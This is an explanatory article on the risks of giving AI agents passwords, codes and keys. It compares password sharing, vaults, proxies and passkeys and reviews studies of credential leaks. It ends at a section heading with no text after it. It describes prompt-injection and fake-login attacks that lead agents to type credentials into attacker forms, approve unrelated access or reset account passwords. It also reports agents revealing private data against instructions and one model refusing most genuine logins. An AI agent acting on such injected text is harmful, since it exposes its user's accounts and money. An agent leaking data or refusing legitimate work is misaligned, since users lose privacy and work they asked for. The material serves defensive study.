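# Should AI agents hold passwords, keys and other secrets for the people they serve?

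## What a secret proves, and what changes when an agent holds it

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing websites, filling in forms, making payments, sending messages and placing calls. Much of this work happens inside accounts that require a credential, which is anything a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. The service may be a website, bank, company or another program. Passwords, one-time codes, card numbers and the long random strings that programs use with one another are all credentials. Engineers designed most everyday credentials for people. An agent that holds one can often do whatever its owner can do, and the service may be unable to tell the agent from its owner.

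Suppose Ana needs to fly a day later than planned and asks an agent to change her ticket for no more than $300. The agent has to log in to her airline account, enter a one-time code the airline emails her, and pay the fare difference with her card. Each step requires a different kind of proof, and Ana takes a different risk with each one she hands over.

### How a service recognises a person

Security engineers sort evidence of identity into three factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's rules for online identity, uses this scheme in its *Digital Identity Model*. Two pieces of evidence of the same type count as one factor. A password and a PIN, for example, are both things you know, and a thief who can learn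 one can probably learn the other.

Biometrics play a smaller role in authentication than people tend to expect. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allow a fingerprint or face scan only in combination with a physical device, prohibit voice comparison, and require services to offer every user another method. A typical phone compares the fingerprint on the device and then unlocks a key stored there, so the website never receives the fingerprint. Services nearly always receive evidence about a secret, such as that key.

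That evidence shows only that somebody controls Ana's secret. NIST's *Glossary* defines authenticating as proving "possession and control" of something that the service has linked to the person's account. The service then infers that the person is Ana, because nobody else should have her secret. This inference fails when a thief copies her password, and also when Ana, with the best of intentions, gives it to an agent. The login still succeeds, but it now shows only that the request came from Ana, her agent, or whoever has gained control of her agent.

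### Shared secrets and key pairs

A password is a secret shared between Ana and the airline, and it proves her identity only while nobody else knows it. A careful airline stores a scrambled version, so a thief who steals the database still has to guess the password. But Ana sends the real password at every login, so she can type it into a fake airline page by mistake, and anyone who captures it can reuse it later.

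One-time codes remove the second problem. With an authenticator app, the app and the service store the same key, and each computes a short number from that key and, usually, the current time. NIST's rules require a time-based number to change at least every two minutes, and the service may accept it only once. Ana's airline uses the other common version, in which the service generates a random number and sends it over a separate channel. Neither version stops a fraudster who works fast. A fraudster's fake page can collect the code from Ana and pass it to the real airline within seconds, because nothing ties the code to the page where she typed it.

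With a key pair, Ana's device creates two mathematically related numbers, keeps one (the private key) and gives the service the other (the public key). At login, the service sends a new random number, called a challenge. The device signs the challenge with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The service can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so a thief who copies its database cannot use it to log in to an account. Recording a login does not help the thief either, because the next login will use a different challenge.

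Passkeys bring this method to ordinary websites. The standard behind them is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. In outline:

1. When Ana registers, her device makes a new key pair for that one website and sends the site the public key.
2. When she logs in, the site sends a challenge through her browser.
3. The browser checks the domain name of the page she is really on, and the device looks for a key that it made for that domain.
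4. Ana approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs.
5. The site checks the signature against the public key in its records.

Step 3 defeats the fake page. A fraudster can copy the airline's design exactly, but the page sits at another domain, so the device finds no key to use. Ana does not need to notice the fake, and she has no string she could paste into the wrong box. The one exception to the one-site rule is that a company with several domains can publish a list of those that share a passkey. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* describes how browsers check the list. The company controls the list, so a stranger cannot add a site to it.

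W3C describes a passkey login as proof of the "presence and consent" of the user who registered the key, which is more than a password can prove. An agent cannot read a passkey off a screen and type it in. Either Ana approves the login herself, or somebody gives the agent software that holds a key and approves the login without her. In the second case, the signature no longer shows that she was present and consented. Such software is possible to build, since many passkeys already sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, and NIST accordingly classes their keys as exportable.

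### What the agent holds after the login

Once Ana has logged in, the airline's server gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends with each later request so that she doesn't have to enter her password at every click. Apps receive a similar string, called an access token. Many of these strings are bearer credentials, which work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition, that anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it "without demonstrating possession of a cryptographic key". OAuth is the system behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar.

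The alternative is a token that the issuer binds to a private key. The holder must prove possession of that key to use the token, so a copied token is useless by itself, as Zitadel's *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)* explains (Zitadel sells login software of this kind). This protection matters more for agents than for people, because agents pass tokens through configuration files, logs and outside tools, any of which could leak them.

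Binding a token to a key protects only against theft. An agent that has been persuaded to misuse its access still has both the token and the key, so every check will pass. A strong login also does not guarantee a well-protected session. Ana could sign in with a passkey and then let the agent take over the same browser. The session cookie would let the agent use her account freely without ever using her private key.

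### Who is asking, what they may do, and in whose name

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. A password login tends to merge the two, because anyone who logs in can do everything the account allows. Someone who logs in to change one flight can also cancel another or spend the air miles. The scope of a credential is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times that it permits. Ana's $300 limit is in her instruction to the agent, but it isn't part of the scope of her password or card number.

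*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two arrangements that differ in whose name appears on a request. In impersonation, one party, A, receives the rights of another, B, within some context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". In delegation, A keeps its own identity and is known to the service as B's representative. A delegation token can name both parties.

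Companies set up impersonation in this technical sense on purpose, so it need not be an attack. Jones and colleagues note that it can come with a narrow scope, a short life or a single use. Whether the service can see the agent is therefore separate from how much the agent may do. The airline could issue a token that only allows one booking to be changed and still record that Ana made the change herself. To be useful to Ana, delegation must show the airline both that an agent is acting for her and what limits she set. If she hands over her password instead, the airline sees neither, and the agent impersonates her with the widest scope the account has.

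### Why agents are easier to mislead than ordinary programs

Password managers have held people's secrets for years, and NIST requires services to allow them. Agents differ from password managers in how they decide what to do. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. A language model plans the work, and tools let it search, read files, send emails or run commands. Conventional software mostly follows steps that a developer wrote in advance, while an agent can choose its next step based on what it has just read. This is how it can handle an airline page that nobody prepared it for.

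The agent therefore has to read text written by strangers. On Ana's errand, it reads the airline's pages, including whatever third parties have placed on them. To fetch the code, it also reads her inbox, where anyone who knows her address can put a message.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker needs no access to Ana's computer or to the agent itself, which is why Kim and colleagues call this kind of threat highly realistic.

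A program becomes a confused deputy when someone else gets it to misuse its legitimate authority. Zitadel gives the example of an agent that has access to an employee's whole Google Drive when its task needs only three folders. An injected instruction or a bug could then send the agent into the other folders without anyone stealing anything or faking the agent's identity.

Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security. The design choices they compare include how much outside text an agent accepts, how sensitive the data it can reach is, and whether it can change things or only look them up. Ana's errand raises the risk on all three. The agent must read outside text to find the new flight and be able to act to book it.

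### What each of Ana's three steps should prove

| Step | What the airline wants to know | What success shows if the agent holds the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Password login | The account holder is making the request | Someone has a string that will work again tomorrow, for everything in the account |
| Code sent by email | The same person can open the account holder's mailbox right now | The agent can read the mailbox, probably including everything else in it |
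| Card payment of up to $300 | The cardholder agrees to this charge | Someone has the card details, which contain no $300 limit |

The emailed code is weak even without an agent. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibit sending login codes by email, because a password alone may open the mailbox and attackers may intercept or reroute the message. The ban does not cover codes that confirm an address or help a user recover an account. Private companies such as airlines can choose whether to follow the guidelines.

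The emailed code is useful because a thief who has the password will probably not have the mailbox. If an agent has both, an attacker who hijacks it passes both checks. Access to the mailbox may also open accounts unrelated to the flight, because some services send recovery codes by email.

### The question in dispute

In August 2026, two NIST specialists, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, wrote in the NIST post *Back to the Future* that credential sharing is "a bad idea in all contexts". They also reported that giving personal and work credentials to agents "has quickly become a common pattern". The post draws on public comments and talks with industry, so it is good evidence that the practice exists, but it gives no figures to show how common it is.

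Their main reason is accountability. If the records list every action under Ana's name, neither she nor the service can later show whether she or her agent did it. This matters a great deal for bank transfers and health records, the two cases where NIST sees the most serious problem. It matters less for changing a flight, where the obvious counterargument is convenience, since the agent has to log in to do the errand.

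The blanket rule is also hard to apply on consumer websites, as Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge. An employer can give an agent its own identity and permissions inside a company, but a consumer website has little control over which agent a customer brings and may struggle to tell it from a human. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that developed passkeys, is looking at agent credentials that services could link to a user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people will keep sharing secrets with agents unless the secure way is also easy.

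The official rules don't settle the matter either. NIST's 2025 guidelines use "person" for natural persons only and do not explicitly address programs that reach a service's systems on someone's behalf. In February 2026, NIST asked the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, "What constitutes a strong authentication for an AI agent?" Ana cannot wait for the answer. She can hand over the password, log in herself and let the agent continue from there, or use a narrower permission if her airline offers one. To choose, she can compare what the agent could do under each option if someone misled it, and how much of the errand she would still have to do herself.

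## Giving an agent the password, directly or through a vault

Handing over the password is Ana's quickest option. She types it into the chat with her instructions, and the agent logs in. Copies of the password can then end up in several places besides the airline's login form, and some of them remain after the errand is done.

### Where a typed password goes

The password enters the model's context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it chooses its next step. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a browser agent's loop, in which software sends the model the current page, the model picks an action such as a click, and the software carries it out. The software normally sends the conversation so far each time as well. The company that runs the model therefore receives Ana's password repeatedly, and an attacker can use an instruction hidden on the twentieth page to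 request something she typed before the agent opened the first.

Ana can also expose a secret without typing it. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude cannot filter sensitive content out of what it sees. A recovery code on the page becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic saves side panel sessions to the user's history, so Ana, or anyone who gets into her Claude account, can reopen them on other devices.

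Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a password saved in those notes stays there until somebody deletes it. 1Password (2026), which sells a password manager, warns that an agent may save a copy of a password for next time. *Credential management for AI agents* (Sudbeck, 2026), a post on 1Password's blog, quotes a colleague of Sudbeck's on agents like OpenClaw. These agents can reach the user's files, browser and command line, and they often keep a long-term memory file. Criminals design infostealers, malware that collects passwords, to exploit that combination.

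Logs and configuration files create further copies. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that Cursor and Windsurf, two AI coding programs, saved whole conversations in files that any user or program on the computer had permission to read. Claude Desktop gave the same permissions to a configuration file that can contain keys. The developers may have fixed those permissions since April 2025, but malware running under Ana's account can still open a plain text file, and a backup program can copy it to the cloud, where the copy survives after she deletes the original.

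The airline's page also contains the password while the form is filled in. *LoginTrap* (2026) cites research showing that scripts on a page and browser extensions can read a password after a password manager fills it in. People who log in without an agent also run this risk.

After login, a site accepts the session cookie in place of the password. How many of these cookies an agent can use depends on where it runs, and *Mind the Web* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements. An agent installed as a browser extension works in the user's own browser and can use every account already logged in there. An agent that starts a fresh browser on the user's computer has no logins at first. An agent in a remote browser also starts with none, but some products let the user log in there and keep the login for later sessions. The service sets how long a session lasts, which may be minutes at a bank and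 months at a shop. On some sites, changing the password does not end open sessions, so Ana may also have to choose "log out of all devices".

### Why the mailbox opens other accounts

Ana's airline emails her a code, so the agent needs more than her password. The easy solution, access to her mailbox, may be the riskiest permission in the errand. Many websites let customers reset a forgotten password by email. An attacker who controls the agent can enter Ana's address on a shop's "forgot password" page, have the agent open the link the shop sends, and choose a new password. The attacker doesn't need the old password, which then stops working.

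Permission to read mail is enough to reset a password, because the reset link arrives as an incoming message. Old receipts and welcome messages also show which accounts are worth trying. An account is safer if the service requires a passkey or an authenticator code during recovery as well as at login.

Ana can avoid the problem by reading the code and typing it in herself, which interrupts her once. If she wants the agent to work alone, she can open a second mailbox for it and forward only the airline's messages there. The agent could then reset her airline password but not the passwords of her other accounts.

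### How often secrets leak in practice

Researchers have measured leaks mainly among programmers, who connect agents to services with API keys. An API key is a long string that a program presents in place of a username and password. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for linking AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to a resource such as a database or a design tool.

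Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, surveyed 5,205 open-source MCP servers for the security company Astrix. About 88% needed credentials. Some 53% relied on static keys, which typically keep working for a long time, and only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a service issue narrower, shorter-lived tokens. Skverer had a language model classify each server from its README (introductory file), not its code. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of the servers, and Skverer considers the 88% figure the most likely to be wrong. Still, static keys outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, and modest errors would not reverse that.

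Servers often have to ask for a long-term key because, as Trail of Bits points out, many services do not support OAuth. The servers' instructions can also make the key less safe. Oliveira and Fiser reviewed servers for the security company Trend Micro and report in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* that the instructions for about 48% of them recommend insecure ways of storing secrets. Popular setup guides often have users write the key straight into a configuration file.

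Some users publish that file along with their code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files made public on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 2,117 were confirmed valid, but others may also have worked, since GitGuardian cannot check every kind of secret automatically. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid secrets, and database connection strings made up 14%. MCP accounts for a very small part of a much older problem. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. More than 64% of the leaked credentials that worked in 2022 still worked when the company retested them in January 2026.

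The most detailed study looked at agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that an agent uses for a particular kind of task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP. They searched the instructions and code for suspicious handling of secrets, then ran 3,156 candidates in isolated containers holding fake credentials. Each fake carried a unique mark so the researchers could trace it if it leaked. Three reviewers then compared each suspicious skill's behavior with its description.

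Chen and colleagues confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 leaked because of careless developers, and the other 83 were malicious. In 237 skills, the fake credentials leaked reliably only when the researchers planted a hostile instruction in something the skill read. The other 283 leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs. The researchers also write that 466 skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

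The most common mistake is forgetting to remove a line of code that prints a login token to the screen during testing. This would do little harm in ordinary software, but agent software captures printed output and passes it to the model. The token then enters the context, where anyone who can question or mislead the agent may be able to get it out. Such output made up 73.5% of the issues in the carelessly written skills. Most developers who had written a secret into their code removed it after the researchers reported it, but the secrets remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

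These studies provide evidence about programmers' keys. None of them measures how many people type an airline password into a chat, or how much money anyone lost after a leak. Leaks through printed output still matter to Ana, because that output would carry her password into the context just as easily as a developer's token.

### The case for handing over the password

Most consumer websites let an agent in only through a login form made for people. An agent that cannot get past the form cannot change a flight, order groceries or pay a bill. Even the new products from password managers work by filling in that form. Advice never to share a password therefore often amounts to advice not to use an agent for anything that needs an account.

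Users who log in themselves lose much of the benefit of having an agent. For example, someone who wants an agent to watch for a cheaper flight overnight would have to get up and log in again each time the airline ended the session. SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026) reports that before the integrations of 2026, users had to either paste their credentials into the agent's context or authenticate by hand at every step. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, similarly explains that people give the agent their password when it pauses at a login page so that it won't stop halfway.

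For some people the login is the hardest part of the task. People with a tremor may mistype a long password, those with poor sight may not find the right box, and those with memory loss may forget which password belongs to which site. Many of them now rely on a relative or paid carer, who learns the password and sees the account. An agent could let them bank or shop at any hour without asking anyone. A rule that every user must log in personally would exclude the people who stand to gain the most independence.

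People also share logins already. Couples share one electricity account, and adult children pay their parents' bills online. Human helpers sometimes steal, and they can be harder to refuse than software. If society tolerates a daughter knowing her father's shopping password, it is fair to ask why an agent should face a stricter rule.

Giving an agent a password differs from giving it to a daughter in two ways. An agent might obey a web page that says "send me the password", which a daughter normally would not. It can also leave copies of the password in a chat history, a log file and a backup, while she can simply remember it. The danger depends on the account. A stolen grocery login with no saved card does little harm, provided its owner doesn't use the same password elsewhere.

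There is little evidence of how many people share passwords with agents. 1Password, which sells the alternative, calls it "a common shortcut", and Wang writes on the company's blog that users often do it. NIST's specialists also called it common, but none of these sources gives a number. 1Password is working with Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, which suggests real demand but does not show how many of their users paste in passwords today.

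The convenience case establishes that agents need to get into accounts, but several designs let them do so without the model reading the password.

### Four ways to keep the password from the model

| Design | What the model sees of the secret | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| The user logs in personally | Nothing, if the agent stops watching during the login | Takes over at every login |
| Placeholders | A name such as "airline_password", though the value can slip through | Stores the value once and lists the permitted sites |
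| A vault fills the form | The username and the name of the saved login | Approves a request |
| A proxy adds the key | Nothing, only the service's replies | Sets up the key once |

**Ana logs in herself.** The agent stops at the login page, Ana types her password and the emailed code, and the agent continues. This works on any site and with any kind of login, including passkeys if the browser can reach the device that holds hers. The agent gets no access to her mailbox. For this to protect her well, the agent must stop taking screenshots while she types. The protection is also weaker if the browser runs on the agent company's computers, because her keystrokes pass through them.

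With **placeholders**, the user stores the real value in the agent's software and refers to it by name. In the simple version, the software gives the model only the name. The model answers with an action such as "type airline_password in box 4", and the software swaps in the value just before typing. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) traces this version to the open-source project Browser Use. The model still chooses the box, so if it makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction, the software may type the real password into the wrong page.

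Browser Use has since added safeguards. According to its *Sensitive data*, the user can restrict a secret to particular sites, and the software checks the address of the part of the page that will receive the keystrokes. If it can't determine that address, it types nothing. It also searches the text going back to the model and blanks out the secret, even if the secret is reversed or re-encoded.

The project warns that the feature "is not a sandbox". The feature does not blank out screenshots, so a password in a visible field reaches the model as an image. The model can also write code that reads the stored values when the agent runs it. According to the documentation for the Browser Use hosted service, an agent with access to the browser can retrieve a value once the software has typed it. Placeholders prevent most accidental exposure, but they offer weak protection against an agent that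 someone has turned against its user.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a research system that applies the idea to private data in general. The user writes "my passport number" instead of the number, and a separate database holds the value. The system tracks where each item goes and prompts the user before it reaches a new recipient. In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked every data disclosure attack and lowered the agent's task completion rate by at most 10%. However, it needs services with well-defined programming interfaces, which many consumer websites lack. It also protects only confidentiality, so an agent under GAAP could still cancel the wrong flight.

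**Vaults.** A password manager already stores the secret and knows which site it belongs to, so it can act as the custodian, the component that keeps a secret outside the model and uses it when the rules allow. 1Password introduced a version for agents in October 2025 with Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents. It added Claude in July 2026 and announced a broader product, 1Password for Agents, that October, with some integrations still to come. In the Claude version, as 1Password describes it, a login goes like this:

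1. Claude reaches the login page and asks 1Password for access to that site, with a short reason if it chooses.
2. 1Password shows Ana the request in its own app. She can approve it, pick a different login or refuse.
3. Claude stops reading the page.
4. 1Password checks that the page belongs to a website saved with that login, fills in the form and submits it.
5. Claude resumes and learns only whether the login succeeded. If it failed, 1Password has already cleared the form.

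The check in step 4 protects against fake pages much as a passkey does, even if they fool Claude. The approval lasts for one agent session, and 1Password discards the login when that session ends or after nine hours, whichever comes first. Claude can see the title, username and website of each login Ana approved, but never the password.

This is a clear improvement on pasting a password into a chat, though the description comes from 1Password, which sells it. The company says it accepts the risks that malware with enough access to Ana's computer can interfere and that scripts on the airline's own page can read the form's contents.

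1Password can also fill in one-time codes from an authenticator app if Ana keeps the app's key in her vault. A single approval then releases both her password and her second factor, which is convenient but makes the vault more valuable to a thief. 1Password cannot generate the random code that Ana's airline sends by email, so she would still have to type that code herself or give the agent access to her mailbox.

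**Proxies.** A proxy is a program that sits between the agent and a service. It suits API keys better than website passwords. The agent sends its request without a key. The proxy checks the destination, adds the key, forwards the request and returns only the reply, so the key never enters the model's context or the agent's files. Because every request passes through the proxy, its operator can also block some kinds of request, such as deletions.

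A less complete design keeps the key in a vault until the program that needs it starts. Astrix published one such tool with Skverer's survey. The tool fetches the key and passes it to the MCP server as an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. This keeps the key out of configuration files, but the running server still holds it. Skverer acknowledges that the tool does nothing about keys that permit too much or last too long.

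Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, use the term "authorization by exposure" for the usual practice, in which the user lets an agent act by putting a reusable secret within its reach. They compared several vaults and proxies using public documentation. Two of the systems, Aegis and IronClaw, keep the secret safe even if an attacker takes over the agent, but none of the vaults or proxies ties the user's approval to one specific operation. Yu and colleagues are promoting their own protocol, which does, so they chose a test that favours it. The distinction is still sound, because a proxy that adds a valid key to every request will also add it to a harmful one unless a rule blocks that request.

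Ganesan (2026) also objects, in *Agent Authenticator*, that the hidden secrets are still bearer tokens, so a thief who breaks into the vault or proxy can use them from anywhere. These designs concentrate the secrets in one place, which helps if the vault or proxy is harder to attack than scattered chat logs and configuration files, as a well-run one should be.

### What an open session still allows

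Once Ana is logged in to the airline, the agent has the same session whether she typed the password, used a placeholder or approved a request from her vault. That session gives the agent access to her whole account, including any passport details she has saved. 1Password says its guarantees do not cover "the agent's behavior once a session exists".

A session can lead to permanent control of the account. If the airline lets a logged-in customer change her email address without entering the password again, a hijacked agent can replace Ana's address with an attacker's. The attacker then requests a password reset and receives the link, so Ana loses the account even though her original password never left the vault. An agent could also connect an outside app that keeps its access after Ana logs out. *The Agent Clicks Approve* reports that injected text on a page led browser agents to approve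 access that had nothing to do with their task.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether agents that had read private information on one website would reveal it on another. In 61.1% of sessions, they revealed it through the options they chose, even though the user had told them not to disclose it. An agent that can open more accounts in the same browser has more private information it could reveal.

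Ana can limit the damage by giving the agent a separate browser profile, a copy of the browser with its own cookies, logged in only to the airline account. Anthropic recommends a profile without access to banking, health or government accounts, and strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts. Before she starts, Ana can remove her saved card so the agent can't pay with it. When the errand is over, she can log out, then check the account's email address and its list of connected apps.

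## How attackers turn a trusted agent into an impersonator

An attacker can act as Ana by stealing her password or session cookie and using it from another computer. An attacker can also mislead the agent already using the secret, without stealing it. Either way, the airline receives requests with valid credentials and records them as Ana's.

### Stealing the secret or steering the agent

A thief who steals Ana's password can use it from anywhere, without the agent, until she notices and changes it. The thief can also sell it or try it on other sites. But the thief still has to log in, and many services check logins from unfamiliar devices more closely. Ana's airline, for example, would email her a code.

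An attacker who steers the agent avoids those checks, because the requests come from Ana's own browser in a session she approved. But the attacker can do only what the agent can do, and usually only until the session ends.

Hiding the password from the model, as a vault does, protects the password from theft but doesn't stop an attacker from controlling the agent. A hijacked agent that is already logged in to Ana's account can still spend her air miles on a stranger's ticket.

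An attacker doesn't always need to plant a command. Besides prompt injection through web pages and documents, Kim and colleagues list hostile instructions in tool descriptions and false data that contains no instructions. If an agent pays invoices, an invoice with the attacker's bank account number may be enough, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands won't flag it. Fake login pages work similarly, by deceiving an agent that is still trying to do what its user asked.

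### How often agents fall for a fake login

*LoginTrap*, a study from August 2026, tested whether a web page could get an agent to log in when its task gave it no reason to. The researchers copied 80 real pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, from the existing Mind2Web collection.

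The researchers gave each copy a pop-up that presented login as a necessary step, in words that suited the page. The pop-up had a close button and a login button, which led to a form the researchers controlled that asked for private details. They had given each agent invented details as background to its task, and they counted an attack as a success only if the agent typed some of those details into the form.

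The researchers assumed an attacker who knew only the content of the page, so they wrote each message without using the user's task, the model or the agent software.

The researchers first ran four models in the agent software Browser Use: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked the false login in 93% of tasks and typed in private details in 86%. They also gave each page up to nine attempts across three tasks, and every page succeeded at least once against every model.

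Next they kept GPT-4o and changed the software around it. In Browser Use, the model picks each action directly. LiteWebAgent describes an action first and then looks for the matching element on the page, while Skyvern has separate components for planning, acting and checking. The attack succeeded in 68% to 89% of tasks, depending on the software, with an average of 79%. The researchers suggest that Skyvern's checker may help the attacker, because once the agent has accepted the fake login as part of its job, the checker keeps it working until the form is complete.

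Some agents escaped the attack by accident. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 often clicked the fake login but then left the form half finished, stopped early or returned to the original task. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes, so it would leak more credentials unless its judgement also improved.

The 86% applies only to agents that have already reached a hostile page, and the study does not estimate how often that happens to real users. The agents also had the private details in their context. A vault that checks the site's address would have withheld a password from a copied page, but the agent could still have typed in a name or phone number. The researchers tried adding defences to the user's instructions and the agent's standing instructions, and checking the agent's actions. These measures reduced the leaks but did not end them.

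Other attacks succeed less often, which is a reason not to treat 86% as a general hijack rate. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* measured how often persuasive text in a page's interface diverted agents from realistic tasks. The rate averaged 25% across six models and ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Newer models and the cost of caution

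The four models tested in *LoginTrap* are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven others, most of them newer, on logins to 15 invented services. In one set of tests, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in, and only half the links were genuine.

Every model sent private details to some of the bad links. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19.9% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.2%, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 40.6% and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B in 76.7%. Some pages prompted for more identity and financial details after the login, and the agents supplied those too.

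These rates include links to the correct address without encryption, which many people would not call fake. Ahmed and colleagues count them because someone on the network could read the password. Opus 4.8 logged in through 90.6% of these links but only 9.4% of those with a misspelled name. The unencrypted links made up one in eight of the bad links but more than a third of its leaks, so it was much better at spotting an impostor than its overall score suggests.

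In another set of tests, the agents sorted an inbox and nobody asked them to log in anywhere. Opus 4.8 leaked details in 1.8% of the phishing cases, but mostly because it avoided logging in at all. It also failed to log in for 88.3% of the genuine messages that called for it.

Giving the agent the service's official address and telling it to compare that address with the link worked better. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine logins. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. A password manager makes the same comparison in ordinary code, so the check doesn't depend on a model following an instruction.

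Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent that avoided a fake link could find the real site and finish the task. GPT-5-mini did best, at 27.7%. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but completed none of the tasks. Its user would have had to step in every time, which brings back the inconvenience that leads people to share passwords.

### When another agent guards the passwords

Some developers divide a job among several agents and let only one of them reach the saved passwords. Unlike a vault, this setup relies on a language model to decide when to release a password. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared such a team with a single agent that had the same tools.

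In their phishing test, the user asked the system to reply to an email from Bob and look at the product link in it. The link led to a page at ebuy.shop that displayed an Amazon sign-in form. In the team, one agent read the email and passed the link to a shopping agent, which saw the form and asked the credential manager for the Amazon password. The credential manager usually supplied it without checking the address.

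Malla and Siby ran 288 trials with four models, and in 241 of them the attacker received the full username and password. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 leaked in at least 96% of trials, so it made little difference whether they worked alone or in a team. GPT-5.4 was the only model that often resisted, leaking in 11% of trials as a single agent but 69% as a team.

A likely reason is that context is lost at each handover. The agent that opened the email had information showing that the link came from a message, but the credential manager received what looked like a routine request for the Amazon password. Malla and Siby also argue that agents trust a request from a teammate more than the same request from outside.

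Stricter instructions helped the two GPT teams somewhat and had almost no effect on the Claude models. For the GPT-5.4 team, leaks fell from 11 of 12 trials (92%) to 7 of 12 (58%), but with so few trials, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In five trials, the agents remarked that the page's title did not match its address, but in three of those they still leaked the password. The agents looked for a saved login for ebuy.shop, found none and tried the one for Amazon. A fixed rule that releases the Amazon password only to Amazon's own site would have stopped this attack in all 288 trials.

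That rule would not have stopped another attack in the same study, which targeted the agent's session data. The user asked the agent to buy something and to look online for a fix if anything went wrong. The shop returned an error, and a planted forum post led the agent to upload that data to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 32% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 61% to 64% with the other models.

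Here too, the effect of teamwork varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 58% of trials as a team and 6% alone, while GPT-5.2 leaked in 47% as a team and 75% alone. Malla and Siby traced most of the failed attacks on the GPT teams to agents that wrongly concluded they lacked a tool for the next step, a mistake that would also have spoiled a legitimate task.

### How far the strongest defences have come

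Prompt injection has become much harder against some recent models. Anthropic reports that in an outside benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

Anthropic also ran its own browser tests, with 129 scenarios and ten attack attempts at each. Without added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. When Anthropic turned on one filter that inspects incoming material and another that blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

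This is strong evidence that defences can work, though it comes from the company that sells them. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% of scenarios. The result also depends on the filters. Without them, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but in only 0.93% against Sonnet 5, so a more capable model is evidently not always more resistant.

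Persistence also helps the attacker. In Anthropic's coding tests, which allowed 200 attempts per scenario, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without added safeguards, yet at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. One of the filters cut the number of scenarios to four. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely know the exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying. But an attacker who plants text on a popular page gets one attempt at every agent that visits. At a success rate of 0.2%, ten thousand visits would produce about 20 hijacks.

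Progress has continued since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the outside benchmark, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat and failed more often when it came through tools or outside content. An agent on an errand like Ana's reads mostly outside content. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

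### Three cases from 2025

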